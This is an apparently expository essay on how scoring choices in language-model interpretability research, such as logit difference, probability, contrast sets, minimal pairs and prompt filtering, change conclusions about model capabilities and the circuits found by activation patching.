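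They found that when the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, some models' middle layers first favoured A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers. A logit difference between Q and Z wouldn't reveal this stage, because it doesn't compare either label with the rest of the vocabulary, including A to D.

They kept the logits as well, because normalising hides the effect of components that lower a wrong answer's logit. In the first row of the table of shifted names, " John" has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.002%. If a component lowers that logit by another 5, no probability in the row visibly changes, but the logit difference goes from 4 to 9.

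### Reporting the total next to the difference

The two scores measure different things, so the simplest remedy is to report the logit difference together with $M$, the total probability of the answer set. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues call this total the probability mass on answer choices. Reporting both takes almost no extra computation, because the same run of the model produces both numbers.

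The pair of numbers separates failures that look the same by probability. In this invented example, two models each give " Mary" 1.7%.

| | " Mary" | " John" | Total | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.7% | 92.8% | 94.5% | −4 |
| Model 2 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 1.7% | +4 |

Model 1 is answering the question but choosing the wrong name. Model 2 ranks the right name above the wrong one but is about to write something else. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) similarly separates failing to start an answer from picking the wrong candidate once the answer has started. It measures the second kind of failure by the right candidate's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. Failing to start an answer is a problem of format or of following instructions, which a clearer prompt may fix. Picking the wrong candidate needs a different repair because the problem is in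 retrieving the right item from the context, and only this failure involves the mechanism that researchers look for when they study name choice.

Rescaling probabilities over the answer set keeps the order of the answers but removes information about their total probability. A model that gives the answers a total of 0.001% can then look as certain as one that gives them 99%. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, rescales this way to measure how uncertain a model is between points on a rating scale, and compares the method to a forced-choice experiment. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines confidence both before and after rescaling, which lets readers see how much probability went to spaces, punctuation and opening words.

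A model can put more total probability on the answer choices without choosing among them more accurately. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues compared prompts with and without the question and the list of choices. On MMLU, averaged over models, showing the choices without the question raised the total from about 0% to 67% but changed accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points, but accuracy by 12. The list mostly specified which strings were allowed, and the question helped the models choose among them. In two older models without instruction training, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, accuracy was highest with the prompt that gave the lowest total.

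### Why there is no general cut-off

Guo and colleagues' results show why rejecting every task where the total is below some fixed value doesn't work. Besides the forecasts, they examined a software library that shows a model its own answer and scores that answer by the probability the model gives to the word "True". The Qwen3 models usually wrote something else, often the label "(A" that the prompt had attached to "True". The table gives the AUC after rescaling the probabilities over the permitted words, which for "True" and "False" ranks answers exactly as their logit difference does.

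| What the score should predict | Median total on the permitted words | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reader answers correctly | $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 0.493 |
| Whether the model's own MMLU answer is right | at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.660 |
| Whether the model's own trivia answer is right | at most $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.860 |

All of these totals are so small that any sensible cut-off would reject all three rows, yet the last score is very informative. The probability of "True" alone had an AUC of 0.473 on the same trivia questions, so the logit difference was informative there even though the probability was not. A likely explanation is that the models were answering the right question under another label on the trivia questions, but were answering a different question in the forecasting task. The total is about equally small in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish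 them.

A high total probability can be just as uninformative. In another test, Guo and colleagues added a space before each of five ratings, which raised Qwen3-4B's total for them from about 0.001% to 99.4%. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first-token score couldn't distinguish a 1 from a 5.

Published cut-offs therefore differ with their purpose. Guo and colleagues flag a median probability on the permitted answers below 0.5, because most of the probability then falls elsewhere on at least half the prompts. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) requires 0.90, because its analysis depends on the full distribution over answers but only the five most probable tokens are available. A cut-off of 0.90 on the two names would probably have excluded indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Excluding it would be right for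 someone who needs the model to write the name, but not for someone studying how the model tells Mary from John.

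## What does the choice of wrong answers leave untested?

A contrastive score is any score that compares the right answer with chosen wrong ones. It tests only the distinction between those answers. Their total probability shows how likely the model is to give one of them, but not whether the wrong ones were hard to reject.

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with " Paris" as the right answer. A researcher could score " Paris" against " Rome", against " banana" or against every other token in the vocabulary. One formula covers all three. If $W$ is the set of contrast answers, the right answer's lead over its strongest rival is

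$$d_W = z_c - \max_{w \in W} z_w$$

$d_W$ is the ordinary logit difference when $W$ contains a single contrast answer. When $W$ is the rest of the vocabulary, $d_W$ is positive exactly when the model passes top-1. Adding tokens to $W$ can lower $d_W$ but never raise it, so a model that passes against a large set also passes against any subset of it. The reverse isn't true, and each choice of $W$ allows different shortcuts, which are ways of passing without knowing where the tower is.

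| What the model does | Against " Rome" | Against " banana" | Against every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours whichever word is more common in its training text | passes if " Paris" is more common | passes if " Paris" is more common | fails, because " the" is more common |
| Knows that a city comes next, but not which one | passes about half the time | passes | rarely passes |
| Names Paris whenever a city comes next | passes | passes | passes |
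| Associates "Eiffel" with Paris and ignores the rest of the sentence's meaning | passes | passes | passes if it also knows that a city comes next |

Comparing " Paris" with " banana" mostly tests whether the model predicts a place. Comparing it with " Rome" removes the advantage of predicting the right type of answer. Scoring against every token is the strictest test, but a model that outputs " Paris" after every prompt about a city would still pass. No choice of wrong answers could expose that model on this prompt, because " Paris" is correct here. A second prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", would expose it.

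Testing for the association between "Eiffel" and Paris requires a different second prompt, such as "Gustave Eiffel's birthplace is the city of". The right answer is Dijon, but a model that relies only on the association will favour Paris here too. Whether the association counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. It may be enough to support the claim that the tower's name makes Paris the top answer, but not the claim that the model knows where things are.

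The strictest set of wrong answers has a drawback too, since some of its words aren't wrong. For example, " light" and " love" can both follow "the city of".

### Contrast sets in circuit studies

Published capability checks differ widely in the wrong answers they use. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues compared the right name with the other name in the sentence. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, compared the right letter with the strongest other capital letter. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, compared all the valid years with all the invalid ones. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared " Yes" with " No". In the table, $s$ stands for the last two digits of the start year.

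| Task | Contrast set | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | the other name | $z_A - z_B$ | mean 3.56 |
| Acronym | strongest other capital letter | $z_a - \max_{l \neq a} z_l$ | mean 2.22 |
| Later year | all years up to the start year | $\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$ | mean 81.7% |
| Later year, second score | the year before the start year | $p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$ | mean 6.0% |
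| Larger number | the opposite answer | share of prompts with $z_{\text{right}} > z_{\text{wrong}}$ | 98.1–99.8% |

The first three tasks used GPT-2 small and the last used six newer models. These numbers are weak evidence of which task a model does best, because the wrong answers are much harder to rule out in some tasks than in others.

The wrong answer in the indirect object task makes the test fairly hard, since both names appear in the prompt and a model that copied either at random would average a logit difference of zero. But a model can still score well by merely avoiding the repeated name, so the prompts that mention both names twice were a useful addition.

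### The strongest rival and the 90.2%

In the acronym task, GPT-2 small is given a phrase such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" and should continue with W, then V, then Z. García-Carrasco and colleagues built 800 phrases from unlikely combinations of common nouns so that the model could not have memorised the acronyms. When they scored the second or third letter, the prompt already contained the correct earlier letters.

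Comparing the correct letter with its strongest rival matters here because the most likely mistake is to pick the wrong initial from the phrase. Suppose a model gives W, V and Z a logit of 10 each and every other capital 5. W then leads any letter from outside the phrase by 5, and its average lead over all 25 wrong letters is 4.6. Its lead over the strongest rival is 0, which correctly shows that the model fails to pick out the initial that comes first.

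A strongest-rival score has a lower baseline than an ordinary logit difference. If a model knows nothing and its logits for the 26 letters vary independently along the same bell curve, the right letter's logit will on average equal that of any one rival but be about two standard deviations below the highest of the 25 rivals. The right letter will have the highest logit in only about one prompt in 26. The score did become negative when García-Carrasco and colleagues disabled all of the model's attention heads. A mean of +2.22 is therefore stronger evidence than the same figure would be against one randomly chosen letter.

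The paper converts 2.22 to an average probability difference of about 90.2%. But $1/(1+e^{-2.22}) \approx 0.902$ is the right letter's share of the combined probability of that letter and its strongest rival. It is neither a difference nor the letter's probability in the model's output. For a prompt with a lead of exactly 2.22, the possible readings are as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
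| Right letter's share against its strongest rival | 90.2% |
| Difference between the two shares | 80.4% |
| Right letter's share among all 26 capitals | 26.9% to 90.2% |
| Right letter's probability in the full vocabulary | anything up to 90.2% |

The 26.9% comes from supposing that all 25 wrong letters tie with the strongest one, which gives $1/(1+25e^{-2.22})$. Even then, the right letter would be well ahead of each wrong one. The mistake doesn't affect the circuit analysis, which used the logit difference throughout, but a reader could easily take 90.2% to mean that GPT-2 small nearly always writes the right letter, which a mean can't show. The mean also combines the three letter positions, and the paper reports that the model is more confident about the last letter than the first.

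### Valid years against invalid years

Hanna and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation, so they compared the total probability of the valid years with that of the invalid ones. Over 10,000 sentences, the valid total was higher by an average of 81.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 19.3.

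The paper calls $p_y$ the probability of a two-digit year, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of the full vocabulary or only of the two-digit numbers. If $V$ is the mean total probability on valid years and $I$ is the mean total on invalid ones, then $V - I = 0.817$ and $V + I$ can't exceed 1, so $V$ lies between 81.7% and 90.9% under either reading. A large difference of probabilities therefore guarantees a large total probability on valid years, but a large logit difference doesn't. The separate finding that the model's top choice was valid on every sentence is consistent with this.

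But a model could score 100% by always answering 99, without looking at the start year. To catch this, Hanna and colleagues added the second score, cutoff sharpness, which compares the probability of the year just after the start year with that of the year just before it. Always answering 99 scores zero on sharpness unless the start year is 98, so it averages about 1%.

GPT-2 small's sharpness of 6.0% isn't directly comparable to its 81.7%, because the two scores have very different practical ceilings. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 17 years after the start year would make no mistakes and have a sharpness of 1/17, or 5.9%. GPT-2 small does something similar, since its probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because wars and pilgrimages seldom last longer. Sharpness also varies a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. Some of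 this variation is unavoidable, because a late start year leaves fewer valid years to spread the probability over.

A model can pass on both scores by always continuing a year with a larger one, because every sentence in the set calls for a later year. When Hanna and colleagues changed the prompt to "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicted numbers above 32, using the same circuit. It made the same error with years BC. After "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated 32. The 81.7% therefore supports the claim that the model favours later years in these sentences, but not the claim that it works out which of two comparisons the sentence asks for. The prompts with the opposite right answer revealed this problem, which more wrong years in the contrast set would not have done.

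### " Yes" against " No"

Bhardia and colleagues asked questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer, " Yes" or " No", had a higher logit than the other. They used 1,000 random prompts and studied only models with at least 98% accuracy. Of the six they kept, Llama3-8b-instruct had the lowest accuracy, at 98.1%, while Qwen3-1.7b and Gemma2-9b-instruct both scored 99.8%.

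This is pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't establish that a model would write either word. It does rule out a model that always gives the same answer, which would score about 50% on random pairs. The 98% bar also rules out some crude ways of comparing numbers, but not all. If both numbers are drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999, they share a first digit in one pair out of nine. A model that compared only first digits and guessed when they matched would score 94.4% and miss the bar. The first two digits match in only one pair out of 90, so a model that compared only those and guessed when they matched would score 99.4% and pass without using the last two digits.

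The pair in the example question, 1923 and 1987, is one of the rare pairs for which this shortcut doesn't work. A second set of only such pairs would show whether the models use the shortcut.

### What grammar tests found

Researchers who study grammar in language models met the same problem with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated many pairs from templates and measured pairwise accuracy on them, expecting a model to give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For example, it should give "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is".

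A template needs a verb, and researchers usually tried only a few. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, asked what would happen with many. They distinguished two goals. One is to find out whether a model can conjugate any verb, and for this they averaged pairwise accuracy over a long list, giving every verb equal weight. The other is to find out whether the verbs a model would actually produce are correct. For this they used a share of probability:

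$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} p(\ell_+)}{\sum_{\ell} \left[p(\ell_+) + p(\ell_-)\right]}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the verbs, $\ell_+$ is the correct form and $\ell_-$ the incorrect one. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" 60%, "is" 10%, "exist" 10% and "exists" 20%. A test with only the verb "be" gives a perfect score of 1. With equal weights, the model gets one verb out of two, or 0.5. Weighted by probability, the score is 0.7.

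The same three scores for GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, came out as follows, with 1,265 verbs on the long list.

| Sentences | A few chosen verbs | Many verbs, equal weight | Many verbs, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Relative clause between subject and verb | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
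| BLiMP, a broader collection of minimal pairs | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The chosen verbs made the model look more systematic than it was. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because GPT-2 reads only the words to the left, and a plural verb after a singular subject can be read as a noun. For example, "The officer experience" could continue with "is overwhelming". Newman and colleagues point out that this can't happen when other words separate the subject and verb, yet the score in those sentences still fell from 0.99 to 0.89. BERT's accuracy on sentences with an object relative clause was over 94% for verbs in the top 90% of its probability and under 80% for verbs in the bottom 0.001%.

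A short list of test verbs can also make a model look worse. For "The senators that the skater [blank] are young", the test verbs were "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT conjugated one of the three wrongly. The verbs it found most probable were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it conjugated all four correctly. So a poor result on a few hand-picked verbs doesn't necessarily predict what the model writes.

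The weighted score is a share of the probability on the listed present-tense forms, so it doesn't measure how much probability the model gave to past tenses, adverbs or anything else outside the list.

### Pairs the model would never write

In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) looked for errors that English–German translation systems don't make, to test whether contrastive scores predict what the systems write. Two deliberately implausible hypotheses were that the systems replace ordinary nouns with "Ding" (German for "thing") and that they use the genitive after prepositions that need the dative. Both errors are very rare in real machine translations. For comparison, they also tested two errors that such systems do make: dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

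For each error, the test pairs correct translations with copies that contain the error. One set of correct translations was written by people, and the other came from commercial systems. The figures below show how often small models trained to imitate a larger one preferred the correct version.

| Error in the faulty copy | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| A noun becomes "Ding" | 94.7% | 98.7% |
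| Genitive instead of dative | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing "un-" | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 71.3% | 86.3% |

From the human-based results alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the models write "Ding" for a noun about once in 20 sentences. Those results are probably misleading because neither sentence in a human-based pair resembled anything the models would produce. On average, the models' own translation was about 12 times as probable per token as the preferred sentence in a human-based pair, but only about twice as probable as the preferred sentence in a machine-based pair.

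If a model fails a pairwise check, the correct sentence is not its most probable translation, but the model may still write a third sentence that is also free of the error. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend pairs built from machine-generated text for testing what a model will write, and human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text. Their machine-based sets may also be somewhat easier, which could account for part of the improvement. They dropped translations they couldn't check automatically, and they acknowledge that these sets may lack the more ambiguous cases.

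### Why matching works

Critics of minimal pairs object that if probability reflected grammar, one cut-off should separate all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones, without any pairing. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker first chooses a message and then expresses it, usually correctly but occasionally with an error. If $m$ is the message and $\epsilon$ the small chance of an error, then approximately

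$$\log P(\text{correct}) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(\text{faulty}) \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \text{constant}$$

When both sentences express the same message, subtracting one line from the other cancels $\log P(m)$, much as $\log Z$ cancels in a logit difference. The remaining difference depends on the error.

Suppose a correct sentence has a log-probability of −20 if its message is everyday and −30 if its message is unusual, and a grammatical error lowers either score by 5. The faulty versions then score −25 and −35, so the correct version scores higher in both pairs. But the faulty everyday sentence, at −25, scores higher than the correct unusual one, at −30, so no single cut-off separates the correct sentences from the faulty ones. GPT-2 similarly gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

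Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English data, models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of the standard pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability alone, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The two figures are comparable because an AUC is the accuracy on randomly matched pairs. Careful matching therefore adds at least five points over the best pooled score, and more over uncorrected probability. This supports the explanation, although the models still chose the ungrammatical sentence in about a fifth of the matched pairs.

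The same reasoning applies to one-token answers. " Paris" and " banana" differ in word class, frequency and topic, as well as in whether they name the city where the Eiffel Tower is, so the difference between their logits reflects all of these differences. " Paris" and " Rome" are similar in most of these respects.

### Choosing the wrong answers

The contrast answers should be the same type as the right answer and about as common. Frequency in a large corpus is only a rough guide to a model's preferences, and a neutral prompt such as "She lives in the city of" gives a more direct measure. If " Paris" leads " Oslo" by 3 logits after the neutral prompt, a lead of 3 after a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is gives no evidence that the model knows the tower's location.

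Testing against one wrong answer is too few, for the same reason that one verb was too few. With several, a researcher can report both the average difference and the difference from the strongest wrong answer, which measure different things. It is also useful to record which token was the strongest, because it may change from one model to the next, as the probabilities of wrong choices did in the scaling studies. Two models with the same score may then have been compared against different wrong answers.

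Choosing better wrong answers can't reveal that a model always gives the same answer, so the prompts have to vary too. For their patching experiments, Bhardia and colleagues paired each question whose answer is " Yes" with a copy that swaps the numbers, which makes the answer " No". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so the choice of numbers can't favour either answer. Because the right answers are opposite, a fixed preference for " Yes" cancels out of the pair's mean logit difference, as GPT-2 small's bias towards " John" did. A stricter measure on the same data counts a pair as correct only when both answers are right. The table gives the expected results for a few strategies on random numbers, ignoring ties.

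| Strategy | Prompts right | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Always " Yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| " Yes" if the first number is in the upper half of the range | 75% | 50% |
| Real comparison | 100% | 100% |

Some grammar tests compare more than two sentences, because a single comparison could reflect some other property of the words. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) describes a test with sentences in which "kicked" at first looks like the main verb but turns out not to be. The test compares the probability the model assigns, in four related sentences, to the word that rules out the main-verb reading.

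For facts with many possible answers, the equivalent is a grid in which every answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the others. In this invented example, a model's baseline logits are 3 for " Paris", 1 for " Rome" and 0 for " Oslo" on every prompt, and mentioning a landmark adds 2.5 to the logit of its city.

| Prompt | " Paris" | " Rome" | " Oslo" | Lead over strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
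| Eiffel Tower | **5.5** | 1 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Colosseum | 3 | **3.5** | 0 | +0.5 |
| Munch Museum | 3 | 1 | **2.5** | −0.5 |

The six differences between a right and a wrong city average 2.5, exactly the effect of the landmark, because the model's fixed preference for each city is added twice and subtracted twice. The right city's lead over its strongest rival averages only 1.5, because " Paris" is the strongest rival on both of the other prompts and so the fixed preferences don't cancel. If the researcher had tested only the Eiffel Tower against " Oslo", the difference would have been 5.5, more than half of it due to the preference for " Paris". The grid shows that the landmarks do affect the model's choice, but too weakly to put " Oslo" ahead of " Paris" when the question is about Oslo.

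## How does the score change which prompts and model parts are studied?

In the grid of landmarks and cities, a researcher who kept only the prompts the model gets right would study the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum and drop the Munch Museum. But the museum raises the logit of " Oslo" by 2.5, as much as the other landmarks raise their cities' logits, so the mechanism works equally well on all three prompts. The filter drops the museum only because " Paris" has a higher baseline logit than " Oslo".

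### Which prompts survive a filter

Filtering by top-1 and filtering by a positive logit difference select different sets of prompts. On indirect object identification, a top-1 filter drops about 8% of prompts on which GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the wrong one. A study that uses this filter covers only prompts where the right name is the model's most likely next token. The filter would also have discarded nearly all the keys prompts in the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, so a circuit found with it would give almost no evidence about how the model handles them.

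There is a good reason to filter. Researchers often express the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the clean run, on the original prompt, and the corrupted run, on the altered one:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit difference. If the clean and corrupted values are 3.5 and −3.5, a patch that adds 0.4 restores 6% of the gap. If they are 0.1 and −0.1, the same patch restores 200%. A few prompts on which the model has no real preference can therefore swamp an average of these fractions.

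But capability has to be measured before the prompts are filtered, because filtering can make a model with no ability look accurate. Suppose a model has no ability at a task, and its logit differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Keeping only the prompts with positive differences leaves half of them, with a pairwise accuracy of 100% and a mean difference of 0.8. Readers also need to know what share of the prompts was kept.

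In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several ways of patching and chose their prompts differently for different tasks. For arithmetic, they drew 200 prompts and discarded those where the top token of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was wrong. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts with equal lengths and different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Their main text gives 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these prompts, but their appendix gives it as the mean probability of the correct token, with a mean logit difference of 6.85. The appendix is probably right, since it lists the same two measures for two other models.

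The number of prompts a top-1 filter would keep depends on whether 49.0% is an accuracy or a mean probability. If it is the accuracy, the filter would keep about 142 of the 290 prompts. Each prompt also serves as the corrupted version of its partner, so a strict filter would require the model to answer both correctly. That would leave at most 71 pairs, and only about 35 if errors in the two prompts were independent. If 49.0% is a mean probability, the number of prompts that would pass can't be calculated from it. Under either reading, a filter for positive logit differences would probably keep most of the set, because a difference of 6.85 makes the right answer about 940 times as probable as the partner prompt's answer.

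### How a recent benchmark filters

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables inside models, and measured four models' accuracy under greedy decoding before any analysis. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on the benchmark and report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a model needed at least 75% accuracy on a task to be included for that task.

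The published accuracies don't quite fit that rule. Llama-3.1 8B is included on indirect object identification with 71%, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B is left out of an easy science test with 73%. GPT-2 small has 92% on the indirect object task, so a strict threshold would have kept the smallest model and dropped one about 70 times its size. The larger model probably scores lower because it continues some sentences with another word, as GPT-2 small may do after "the keys", rather than because it is worse at telling two names apart. The accuracies alone can't confirm this.

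After this check, Mueller and colleagues judge circuits by a logit difference. They point out that the metric and the altered prompt both help define the task. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than simply producing the right name.

Another part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a single variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. For these tests, Mueller and colleagues drop individual examples where the model errs on the original prompt or on an altered one. Gemma-2 2B gets 65% of the additions right. If it did equally well on the altered prompts and its errors were independent, about 42% of the prompt pairs would remain. They suggest that future work could extend the method to explain failures, which this filter excludes.

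### The same patch under two scores

The score also affects which parts of the model look important. Meng and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested this by running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring the multilayer perceptrons' clean outputs at each token, five neighbouring layers at a time. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

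| Corruption | Ratio, probability | Ratio, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swapped for another landmark | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token accounts for 81% of the combined effect when measured by probability but 55% when measured by logit difference. With noise, which position matters more depends on the score. A researcher using probability would find strong support for the claim about the last token, while one using logit difference would find activity spread over the whole subject.

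The softmax would produce a gap like this. Suppose only two answers are possible and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, which gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 11.9%, and a patch that adds 4 raises it to 50%. The second patch increases the logit difference twice as much as the first, but increases the probability almost five times as much. Probability therefore makes a moderate difference between two patched positions look larger.

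Dividing by a probability exaggerates differences further. Stolfo and colleagues studied arithmetic using a score based on relative changes in probability. Zhang and Nanda found that this score gave an extremely sharp peak with swapped numbers. They traced the peak to the score's denominator, the right answer's probability in the corrupted run, which is usually tiny. A rise from 0.1% to 2% counts as a 19-fold gain, and a rise from 10% to 30% as a twofold gain.

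### The head that probability missed

In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, lower that name's logit. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads one at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

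| Names changed in the corrupted prompt | Score | Name movers found | Negative name movers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the subject becomes the other name | logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Same | probability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| First mention of each name becomes a random name | logit difference | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Same | probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In the first experiment, the head that went undetected using probability was 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, both counted from 0). The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so the most negative effect a patch could have was −0.03. The effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the cut-off at −0.027. A head therefore had to lower the probability by at least 90% to be detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, or about 73%.

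Unlike probabilities, logits have no lower limit. If every prompt had the average probability, the right name's logit would have to fall by about 1.3 to lower its probability from 0.03 to 0.008, which is a large effect for one head. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with noise instead, the right name still had a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. When they replaced all three name mentions with unrelated names, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head.

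Logit difference can also miss heads that matter. In the first experiment, it identified only one of the three name movers, and changing the corruption revealed the other two. When a small model completed Python documentation, two heads stood out under every score and both kinds of corruption. Such agreement is better evidence that a head matters than a result from a single score and corruption.

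Whether a negative head belongs in the circuit depends on whether the goal is to maximise the logit difference or to match the full model's. Mueller and colleagues measure these goals separately. Both measures use the circuit's logit difference as a fraction of the full model's, after subtracting from each the logit difference that remains when every component is disabled. The first measure averages this fraction over circuits of many sizes, so circuits can score higher by leaving out negative heads and exceeding the model's logit difference. The second averages the fraction's distance from 1, so any departure from the model's logit difference worsens the score. In the competition that Arad and colleagues ran, one method reached 2.43 on the first measure and 0.03 on the second for GPT-2 small's name task. The method must have selected different components for each goal, because fractions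 that average 2.43 are on average at least 1.43 away from 1.

### Why logits suit a search

Heimersheim and Nanda give a general reason to explore with logit differences. A transformer's final internal vector is a sum of the vectors that its components write. Call these vectors $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and let $u_t$ be the vector that the model uses to read off the logit of token $t$. Leaving aside constant terms, and treating the model's final rescaling step as division by a fixed number $\sigma$, the logit difference is

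$$z_c - z_w = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i (u_c - u_w)\cdot o_i$$

Each component adds its own term to the logit difference. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the difference in favour of the other name, whatever the rest of the model does. Its effect on the other name's probability depends on the probabilities before the change. The sum of these terms covers only direct effects. A component can also change the outputs of later components, and the final layer-norm scale $\sigma$ varies somewhat between prompts.

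Top-1 accuracy and other thresholded scores are a poor guide in a search for the components behind a behaviour, because there are usually several. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3 and each of three components adds 2 when restored. Restoring any one of them raises the difference to −1, which doesn't change the answer, so each component's measured effect on accuracy is zero. If one is already restored, restoring either of the others raises the difference to +1 and changes the answer, so the whole gain in accuracy is attributed to the second component. Measured by logit difference, each component's effect is 2 in both cases.

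The choice of score matters even more when other components compensate for a disabled one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups can replace about 70% of the disabled component's effect. The remaining 30% still shows up in the logit difference but may be too small to change any top-1 answer.

They distinguish this exploratory work from confirmation, in which a researcher patches everything outside a proposed circuit at once and checks whether the model can still do the task. Accuracy can suit that test because people often care about whether the model answers correctly. They expect the scores to agree at this stage and treat agreement as stronger evidence than any single score.

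### When damage looks like recovery

A logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit increased or because the wrong answer's decreased. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the second case is a particular risk when patching into a corrupted run, where the model usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely breaks the model and makes its predictions more uniform lowers the wrong answer's logit, so the difference rises.

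Zhang and Nanda's factual pairs show how large the false signal could be. They used each prompt in both roles, so if the average clean difference is 6.85, the average corrupted difference is −6.85. Imagine a patch that wipes out all information and gives every token the same logit. The difference becomes 0, and the formula for the restored fraction gives

$$\frac{0 - (-6.85)}{6.85 - (-6.85)} = 50\%$$

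The patch appears to recover half the behaviour, although the model now gives every token the same probability. The probability of the right answer would reveal this problem, because it would be only 0.002% with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that Zhang and Nanda's own results arose this way. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers, which takes almost no extra work.

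### Half the logit difference and few changed answers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a patch for which the two kinds of score give very different results. They searched GPT-2 small for a single direction (a fixed combination of activations) that encodes whether the indirect object comes first or second in the sentence. To try to make the model choose the wrong name, they patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. Their main score was the share of the original logit difference that the patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit.

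| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multilayer perceptron, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the running sum of all outputs up to layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The results in the second row are less contradictory than they look, because the model's average logit difference is about 3.5. Removing 46.7% of it leaves about 1.9, so the correct name is still well ahead on a typical prompt. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit-based score is better here. Circuits often have several components that send the same signal, and three components with this much effect would together reverse the answer.

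But they also show that this patch is misleading. Its direction combines a part that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later layers with a part that can affect later layers but normally hardly varies. Patching along this direction makes the second part vary with the first, which creates a signal that doesn't normally occur in the model.

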